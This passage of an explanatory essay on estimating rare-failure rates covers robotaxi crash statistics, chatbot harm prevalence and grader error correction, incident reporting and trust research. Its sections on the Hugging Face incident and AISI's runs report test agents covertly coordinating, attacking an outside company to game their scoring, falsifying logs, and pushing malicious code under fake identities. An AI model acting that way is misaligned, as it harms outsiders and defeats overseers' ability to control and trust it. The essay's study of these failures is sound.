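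The first two deaths fall within the areas and dates of the comparison, so they are probably among the three serious crashes. The national average would give 3.0 deaths, but a count of two is too small to show that Waymo does better. Its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's underlying rate could be anywhere from a twelfth of the national average to almost two and a half times it. The national average is also only a rough comparison, since it includes freeways and rural roads and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved.

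Excluding the crashes that Waymo did not cause would leave no deaths, but the comparison would be fair only if the human benchmark also excluded drivers who were not at fault. To learn more, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with a simulated Waymo. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about causes of death such as speeding, but it depends on the company's simulator and cannot include fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

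### Waymo as its own scorekeeper

Kusano oversees safety data research at Waymo, and much of the other published evidence comes from the company or its partners. Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations. Waymo replies that anyone can download the mileage, the crash list and the benchmark and repeat the calculation. The crash reports also go to a regulator that can punish omissions. Outsiders still have to trust Waymo's mileage figures, but the company would have to have overstated them more than fivefold to account for the whole reduction in injury crashes.

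Misclassification is a more realistic concern for serious crashes because there are so few. Waymo requests the police report only when its own filing lists the worst injury as serious or fatal. A crash that Waymo files as moderate would therefore be left out of the count even if the police recorded an incapacitating injury. The human benchmark has no such filter. One missed case would raise Waymo's total by a third, but the reduction would still be about 93%.

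The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently compared Waymo's crashes over about 50 million miles with those of human drivers. Its researchers read the federal reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they reviewed from all companies met that standard, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. On this measure, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common for Waymo, which is very close to the company's own result.

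In the institute's figures, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, only 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. These figures include minor crashes, so they do not contradict Waymo's larger reductions for injuries. The institute had to use Waymo's own mileage data because there was no other source.

Companies that do not publish mileage are much harder to assess. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) presents a way to use their crash reports by comparing the mix of crash types with the mix among human drivers. This can reveal, for example, that a fleet has an unusually large share of rear-end crashes. But the method cannot show whether a company's cars are safe, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. Waymo's results cannot show whether its competitors' cars are safe either, because those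 cars use different sensors and software.

### Which drivers and which streets

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so being safer than this average might not impress a careful driver considering a robotaxi. Waymo argues that the average driver is the right benchmark for public safety, and that nobody has reliable mileage data for sober drivers alone. A study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re used a somewhat stricter benchmark by comparing Waymo with recent models of human-driven cars, which tend to have better safety features. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general.

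Waymo had far fewer serious crashes than expected even against a much tougher benchmark. The human rate in Phoenix, the lowest of the five areas, is about 0.10 per million miles. Applying that rate to all five areas would cut the expected number of serious crashes from 58 to 27, and Waymo's three would still be 89% fewer. To match even the upper end of Waymo's interval, a group of careful drivers would need a serious-crash rate about a seventh of the average. Some drivers may be that safe, but the available mileage data are not enough to identify them.

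The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so it can't support claims about freeway safety. Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites. The five areas in the comparison also get little or no snow, and the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

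### When the software changes

The 271 million miles cover many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part, and it points out that recent versions account for most of the miles. It relies on separate safety reviews to approve each new version.

A few weeks of Waymo's driving could show that a new version is no worse than human drivers, but would be unlikely to reveal that it is worse than the previous version. The human benchmark is about 21 serious crashes per 100 million miles, so under the rule of three, 14 million miles without a serious crash would be enough to show that a version is no worse than human drivers. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week and would cover that distance in about three and a half weeks. But if an update doubled Waymo's own serious-crash rate from 1.1 to 2.2 per 100 million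 miles, the expected number of serious crashes over the same distance would rise only from 0.15 to 0.31, and the company would most likely see none in either case. It would have to look for the problem in simulations, near misses and less serious crashes.

### Failures outside the crash count

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive around the Waymo and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

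Waymo's comparison would leave this crash out because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo. The company excludes crashes without contact because police databases don't list untouched vehicles, so including these crashes would raise Waymo's count but not the count for human drivers. That is a fair reason, but stopping in the wrong place may be a typical failure of driverless cars. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes that involved an injury or an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind. When the Waymo contributed to a crash, it had usually been too cautious. These descriptions come largely from Waymo's own reports.

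Other failures involve no collision. Police in Austin say robotaxis have ignored officers' hand signals and driven around barricades into construction zones, according to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*. San Francisco's fire department logged dozens of cases in 2023 in which driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise got in the way of emergency crews. A patient could die because a driverless car blocked an ambulance, without the death appearing in crash statistics.

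NHTSA opened a federal investigation in October 2025 after a video showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. By early December, Austin's school district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year in which Waymos failed to stop for school buses, including several after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. Waymo then issued a software recall.

Nobody has published how many times a Waymo met a school bus with its stop arm out. If this happened 1,000 times in Austin, the cars failed about once in 50 encounters, but if it happened 100,000 times, they failed about once in 5,000. Waymo's total mileage cannot replace this count, since most miles do not include a stopped school bus. Human drivers also pass buses illegally, but a comparison would require the same missing count for them.

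NHTSA can investigate individual crashes without waiting for a statistically reliable rate. It is also investigating a January 2026 crash near a Santa Monica elementary school, in which a Waymo hit a child at about 6 mph after the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* (2026) says that investigators are considering whether the car was cautious enough for a school area. In Waymo's comparison, this crash is one minor-injury crash among about 183.

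### What cost Cruise its permits

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost permission to run driverless cars in California after a single crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

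Cruise's driving record was too short to establish a rate for crashes this serious. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) drew on only about 750,000 driverless Cruise miles in San Francisco. Human drivers in the city have a serious crash about once every 2.6 million miles, so they would have about 0.3 over that distance. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to correct the pull-over software, and estimated that without the fix, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that estimate is right, this fault added a small or moderate amount to the risk. But the estimate was Cruise's own and did not cover other possible faults.

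The way Cruise disclosed the crash also did damage. California officials said that the video Cruise first showed them ended when the car stopped, before the dragging, and that they learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. The company also left the dragging out of its initial reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it paid a further $500,000.

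Cruise recalled its cars because of the software fault, and federal authorities penalized the company for its reporting. The suspension is harder to attribute to one cause. California let Cruise keep operating for three weeks and acted after learning about the dragging, but that discovery showed both that the car was more dangerous and that the company was less candid than the state had known. In the Dallas death, a human driver also knocked a pedestrian towards a robotaxi, and Waymo kept its permission to operate. That comparison does not isolate the effect of disclosure either, because there is no report that the Waymo dragged the man.

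Cruise's robotaxi business did not recover, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. Regulators had reason to care about the omission from Cruise's crash report even if the fault was rare, because NHTSA's crash data consist largely of what companies choose to write in their reports.

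## Rare harms in chatbot logs and incident reports

Chatbot developers can count every conversation, so they have the exposure data that most accounts of AI failures lack, but they have much more trouble counting harm. A car crash leaves visible damage and often a police report, but when a chatbot encourages a delusion, the only record may be a transcript, and someone has to judge from the text whether anything went wrong. Incident reports usually describe the harm in detail but omit the number of uses in which it could have happened.

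### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how many users in a given week show signs of a mental-health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
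| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* estimated that about 560,000 people a week had possible psychosis or mania, and that each of the other two groups included 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so the three numbers can't be added to get a total.

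OpenAI defined the signs in written guides reviewed by outside mental-health experts, and used an automated system to flag conversations. It did not publish the system's error rates with the estimates. Clinicians on the project agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether the system had flagged conversations correctly. OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so uncommon, small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably.

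These figures count people in distress, not bad replies to them, so they are not failure rates. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut bad replies by 65% in difficult mental-health conversations, but it did not say how common such replies were before or after. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, the first drop would leave 7 bad replies per million messages and the second would leave 0.35. OpenAI also reported that the updated model behaved as intended in 92% of test conversations about mental health, but it had chosen those conversations for their difficulty.

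### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead people into beliefs or actions they might later regret. The researchers, two of them from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

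It is seldom clear from a transcript what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, which they rated from none to severe. For example, a chatbot that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of the original 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases.

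The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment. For software development, which made up about 40% of use, the share was below 1%. The overall rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who asks Claude whether to leave a spouse.

To check Opus 4.5, the main grader, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. The 96% figure is lenient for a study of severe cases, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The researchers deliberately included many conversations that an earlier grader had rated severe. A random 50 would almost certainly have contained no severe distortion of reality.

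The study's grader also made a systematic mistake. One scale measured whether users treated Claude as an authority over them. Among 539 conversations the grader flagged for this, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users demanding that Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge such errors and advise against treating their rates as precise.

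### When most alarms are false

A grader can be right about almost every conversation and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly passes. Suppose a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. In a million conversations, the results would be:

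| | Real cases | Harmless conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Passed | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 alarms, about 8%, are real. Someone who took the share of conversations flagged as the failure rate would report 10.9 cases per 10,000 conversations, nearly 11 times the true rate.

OpenAI describes the same problem in a footnote to its mental-health estimates and compares it to testing for a rare disease. A stricter grader raises fewer false alarms but misses more real cases.

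For rare failures, false alarms usually distort the measured rate more than missed cases do. A grader that misses a tenth of the cases makes the measured rate 10% too low, however rare the failure is, but the effect of a given false-alarm rate grows as the failure becomes rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing service Pinterest uses a language model as a grader to measure daily what share of the content people view breaks its rules. In a measurement like this, if 0.1% of views break a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of its alarms are false.

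Pinterest therefore instructs its grader mainly to avoid false alarms, though the grader must still catch enough real violations. When the measured rate jumps, staff rerun the grader on the same sample and have experts check the items that most affect the rate before accepting the increase as real. Most false alarms are borderline material that narrowly complies with the written rule, and the same may be true of many conversations that graders wrongly call severe.

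### Correcting the estimated rate

Anyone who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them. Let *θ* be the true failure rate and *p* the share of conversations that the grader flags. The flagged conversations are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

*p* = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

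Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes its use with language models as graders. In the example above, *p* is 0.00109, and the formula gives the correct rate, one in 10,000.

The correction works only if the specificity is known very accurately. The next table shows the correction applied to the same 1,090 alarms per million conversations, again with 90% sensitivity.

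| Assumed specificity | Corrected failures per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | below zero |
| 99.90% | 1.0 |
| 99.91% | 2.1 |
| 99.95% | 6.6 |
| 100% | 12.1 |

Changing the specificity by one-hundredth of a percentage point doubles the estimate or makes it impossible, while lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises it only from 1.0 to 1.1 per 10,000. Specificity has the larger effect because the numerator is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers, the share of alarms and the share of false alarms.

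Measuring specificity that accurately requires checking a very large number of harmless conversations. Suppose people check 10,000 and find that the grader wrongly flagged ten. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to nearly 7 per 10,000. To estimate the corrected failure rate to within 50% of its true value, they would have to check about 1.9 million harmless conversations.

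Checking the alarms takes much less work. If people read 300 randomly chosen alarms out of the 1,090 and find that about 8% are real, they can estimate the number of real cases by multiplying that share by the number of alarms and dividing by the sensitivity. The estimate is within about 40% of the true number, apart from any error in the sensitivity. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash narratives that mention pregnancy, used a similar approach. The researchers applied the correction only within a preselected group of narratives, 78% of which were real cases. They warn that the corrected count would have been meaningless for the whole collection, where the prevalence was near one in 1,000.

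Neither chatbot study provides enough information to make the correction. The low rates limit how common false alarms can be. Opus 4.5 rated 0.076% of conversations severe, so it wrongly rated at most about 0.076% of all conversations severe. But that limit is as large as the estimate itself, so most of the severe ratings could be right or most could be wrong. The 50 checked conversations are far too few to tell which, because even if the check found no errors, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

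The correction is less reliable when the grader misses most failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when a grader is little better than guessing, because the formula's denominator is then small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader for AI agents that handle transactions with customers. The grader recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and it flagged nothing at all in one set of conversations. The formula cannot scale up a count of zero, and a clean record from a grader this weak is almost no evidence that the agents worked properly.

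### Harms that never reach the log

Even a perfect grader can judge only what people write to the chatbot. People who end up in hospital after following bad medical advice, or lose a friend over a message Claude drafted, may never return to report it.

Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such as expressions of regret. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. The researchers think both figures are probably too low. Most of the people with distorted beliefs still held them, so they had no reason to express regret. The researchers also could not follow a user from one conversation to the next.

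In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than average. People may like being told that they are right about a spouse or a conspiracy theory. A developer who relied on low ratings or complaints to find this failure would miss many cases and might mistake them for successes.

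Sharma and colleagues studied trends using conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps unrated ones for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This could mean Claude's behaviour got worse, but the researchers could not rule out changes in who left ratings or in how much users trusted AI.

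A transcript can also appear to show harm where there was none. Some conversations that the grader flagged for user vulnerability were long role-plays about fictional characters in crisis. Two of those users said they were in distress themselves or were using the story to work through trauma. For the others, it was unclear from the text alone whether the distress was theirs or the character's.

### The Hugging Face incident

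In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This failure certainly happened, and the record is unusually detailed. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with the safety group Redwood Research and reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work.

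OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 later took part in the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model. Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research attributes roughly 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol in a summary of the investigation.

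One case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. Until the July incident, someone could reasonably have doubted that separate agents would organise themselves to attack an outside company without instructions. It is still unclear how often this could happen and under what conditions.

The case also provides evidence about why the agents misbehaved. OpenAI found 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. METR found that many agents had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored their work, because they wrongly believed that the test would reject an answer obtained by cheating. Developers can act on this without knowing how often such failures occur, for example by removing impossible tasks or giving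 agents an acceptable way to give up.

The two accounts of the incident don't establish how often such attacks occur. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them. If it means 90,000, they would be 0.8%. Neither percentage is the chance that an agent working alone would attack a company, because the 700 shared information and encouraged one another. For estimating how often such an attack begins, they are closer to a single event than to 700 independent failures.

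It is also unclear how many earlier opportunities there were for an attack. Estimating how often unauthorised communication leads to an attack requires counting the times it did not. According to OpenAI, agents had started leaving messages for one another during training in May. The company opened a security incident on 5 July after a related outage, then rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests without understanding the wider significance of the messages. METR's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the training incidents.

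METR found that in at least 7% of the records it evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. The examples were small and easy to notice, and METR did not see agents successfully alter the original records afterwards. But researchers who rely on logs usually assume that the system under study is not trying to falsify them. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

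OpenAI's technical report states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This claim is relevant to the risk for ordinary users, but it is hypothetical, and METR's task did not include checking OpenAI's report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should establish in such cases, including which safeguards were active and whether particular training had reinforced the misbehaviour. Calculating how often such incidents occur would also require the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong.

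### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did publish such a number. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

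Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. The Wilson method, which Sharma and colleagues also used, gives a 95% interval for a proportion *r* observed in *n* runs:

[*r* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))]/(1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For AISI's runs, the interval is 4.5% to 14.4%. The result differed greatly between models:

| Model | Runs with unauthorised action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
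| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All runs | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to this behaviour and every run were independent, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten cases only about 2% of the time. These intervals and the rule of three also assume independence, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI catalogued 19 unauthorised actions and traced most of them to a single sustained line of activity. If this clustering meant that the 122 runs provided only as much information as 30 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to about 3% to 23%.

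AISI also examined these runs because one of them set off a security alarm. Choosing a test after something has gone wrong in it tends to make the failure look more common than it is. AISI is now auditing past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. If it finds none in several thousand comparable runs, the pooled rate will be far below 8%.

The test conditions are a stronger reason not to apply the 8% figure to ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty instruction made it seem that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says the versions it tested are not commercially available and it does not yet know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

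As with elicitation probabilities, converting the result into a deployment rate would require knowing how often real users create similar conditions. It would also require assuming that agents behave the same way with real users as in a test, and AISI does not know whether its agents always understood that their actions were real.

### Databases and reporting duties

Most incidents do not lead to reports as detailed as these. The AI Incident Database, which listed Shumer's lost files as Incident 1671, collects news stories and public submissions and groups those that describe the same event. Researchers can use it to see which kinds of failure have already happened and whether a new one resembles an old one. The number of entries does not measure how dangerous AI is, because it does not account for how much people use AI. The number could rise because more people were using AI, journalists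 had become more interested or editors had worked through a backlog.

Governments have begun to require reports directly from companies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and infrastructure failures.

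The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The reporting duty for high-risk systems therefore starts in December 2027 at the earliest. Most ordinary chatbot use is not classed as high-risk. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

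California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law's narrow definition covers deaths or injuries from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

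Deleting a home folder would not qualify. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so the clause on deception would probably be the most relevant. Lawyers could argue over whether a test of hacking skills was "designed to provoke" an escape from the test.

These laws should make serious incidents harder to hide, but they will not produce failure rates. A California report has to describe the incident and why it qualifies, but it doesn't have to include the number of sessions the model had completed. Without that number, officials will be able to compare the severity of incidents at two companies but not their frequency. The federal order on driverless-car crashes has the same gap.

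### Near misses in aviation

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. NASA has collected confidential reports of such events from pilots, air traffic controllers and others through the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. People therefore have a reason to disclose mistakes that would otherwise stay secret.

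Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. If a company sees 100 near misses for every accident, it can detect a doubling of near misses with about a hundredth of the exposure it would need to detect a doubling of accidents. This shows that accidents have also doubled only if the ratio stays the same. A new filter that stops clumsy attacks but not skilful ones would reduce near misses without reducing accidents.

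OpenAI had near misses before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says that an internal team saw some of this behaviour in late May, but that the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know about the agents' messages. A reporting system might have passed the team's observations to those leaders. The company already had the information, so the problem was not a lack of data.

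NASA warns against using the incident reports it collects to measure how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary. If 500 pilots report straying from their assigned altitude in a year, at least 500 probably did, but the true number could be far higher.

### What drug-safety reports can show

Drug safety is a closer comparison for chatbots, because millions of people use both products in private and only some of the harm becomes known. Trials before approval are too small to reveal very rare side effects, so regulators also collect reports from doctors and patients after a drug goes on sale. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%.

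Nobody knows whether AI failures go unreported at similar rates, but a range this wide would make the number of reports a poor guide to the number of failures. If 82% of file deletions went unreported, 40 reports would imply about 220 deletions, and if 98% did, they would imply 2,000. Even with a known total of 80 million sessions, the failure rate could be anywhere from one in 360,000 to one in 40,000. Dobi and colleagues found a related problem at Pinterest, where confirmed user reports correlated only weakly with how much harmful content people saw.

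Publicity can instead inflate the number of reports. *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes a case in New Zealand, where the maker of a thyroid drug changed the tablets' appearance and inactive ingredients but kept the same active ingredient. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects in 30 years. In the 18 months after the change, it received more than 1,400, while heavy media coverage encouraged people to report symptoms. The complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol also came in a burst after its release, and well-known users' posts may have prompted others to come forward. Even if all the reported losses were real, the number of reports would be a poor guide to whether deletions had become more common.

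Drug-safety analysts partly get around missing exposure data by comparing the share of each drug's reports that describe a given harm. Suppose 40 of 200 complaints about one coding agent (20%) concern deleted files, compared with 100 of 2,000 (5%) for all other agents, so deletions make up four times as large a share of the first agent's complaints. Analysts would treat this as a reason to investigate, not as a measure of risk. Publicity about that agent's deletions could produce the same ratio. As with robotaxi crashes, the mix of reports also cannot show whether one product fails more often overall.

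When a report suggests that a drug causes harm, researchers turn to health records, where they can count everyone who took it. AI developers can use their logs in the same way. OpenAI's researchers did something similar with calculator hacking, which they could measure once they knew what to look for. File deletion should be easier to find in logs than a distorted belief, because the agent has to run a command to delete anything. The grader would still have to work out whether the user wanted the files deleted.

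## Experiments on trust after rare failures

Most people who use an AI system never see its rare failures. If a coding agent deletes files once in 10,000 sessions, then among 1,000 users who each run 1,000 sessions, about 905 would have no deletions, 90 would have one, and five would have two or more. The users with one deletion would see a failure rate of one in 1,000, which is ten times the true rate. If users judged the agent only by their own sessions, most would trust it slightly too much and a few would trust it far too little.

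### Learning from use and learning from reports

The description-experience gap is the difference between the choices people make when someone tells them the odds and those they make when they learn the odds by trial. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews the evidence, much of it from small gambles. In one, people choose between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2. Most people who read the odds accept the certain loss, but most who learn the odds by sampling outcomes take the gamble.

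People who read about a rare event tend to act as if it is more likely than it is, while people who learn about it from experience tend to act as if it is less likely than it is. For events with a probability of 5% or less, choices differed by an average of 13.3 percentage points between the two ways of learning. Across all probabilities, the gap was 18.7 points when one of the options was safe. A choice with a safe option resembles the choice between using an agent and doing the work by hand.

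Small samples explain part of the gap. Someone who samples the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. But people can underweight rare events even with plenty of experience, perhaps because they rely on a few recent or memorable episodes.

Hertwig and Wulff give the example of a vaccine that causes a seizure in two of every 10,000 children. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing a seizure. Doctors who go by their own experience will tend to underrate the risk, while parents who read about it will tend to overrate it. If the same pattern holds for AI, users who have had no trouble with a system will tend to trust it too much, and people who know it mainly from reports of its failures will tend to trust it too little.

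The second half of that prediction is less certain, because the gambles came with exact odds, which news stories about deleted files usually lack. Hertwig and Wulff do cite findings that a risk seems more likely when a warning lists its specific forms, and that just describing an event can make it seem more likely. A story about an erased home folder may well have this effect, but the experiments with gambles cannot show how large it would be.

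Many users have both read about failures and used AI systems themselves, and their own experience often seems to influence them more. Despite scientists' warnings and offers of money to move, nearly 800,000 people live in the most dangerous zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. Similarly, a developer who has run an agent 500 times without a problem may read about Shumer's lost files and keep using it as before. By the rule of three, those 500 runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 6 in 1,000.

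### Ellsberg's urns

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. It is the most direct explanation of how a missing failure rate could cause distrust, because it doesn't require anyone to see or hear about a failure.

Daniel Ellsberg made the idea famous in 1961 with a thought experiment. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn contains 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. A player names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins a prize if the colour matches. Many people prefer the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black.

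No single belief about the second urn can justify both preferences. Preferring the first urn for red implies that the chance of drawing red from the second is below one half, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to one. The players seem to dislike the missing information itself.

Suppose users know that one coding agent deletes files in one of every 10,000 sessions on average. A second agent either never deletes files or does so in one of every 5,000, and users consider the two possibilities equally likely. In a single session, both agents carry a risk of one in 10,000, so an ambiguity-averse user would choose the first because its risk is known. Over 10,000 sessions, however, the first agent has a 63% chance of deleting files at least once, while the second has a 43% chance because it may never delete any. A user who mainly wants to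 avoid any loss over that many sessions would do better with the second agent.

Users can also have a good reason to avoid a system whose failure rate they don't know. The developer has the logs and decides whether to publish the rate, so users may suspect that an unpublished rate is high. An experiment on ambiguity aversion would have to separate this suspicion from a dislike of unknown odds.

A July 2026 experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) provides an indirect test with AI advice. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the unexplained way the AI produces its advice.) The researchers showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI assistant then gave its opinion, and participants could revise their estimate. The researchers told about half of the participants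 that the assistant was right about 76% of the time, and gave them separate accuracy figures for people over and under 21. The others received no information about its accuracy.

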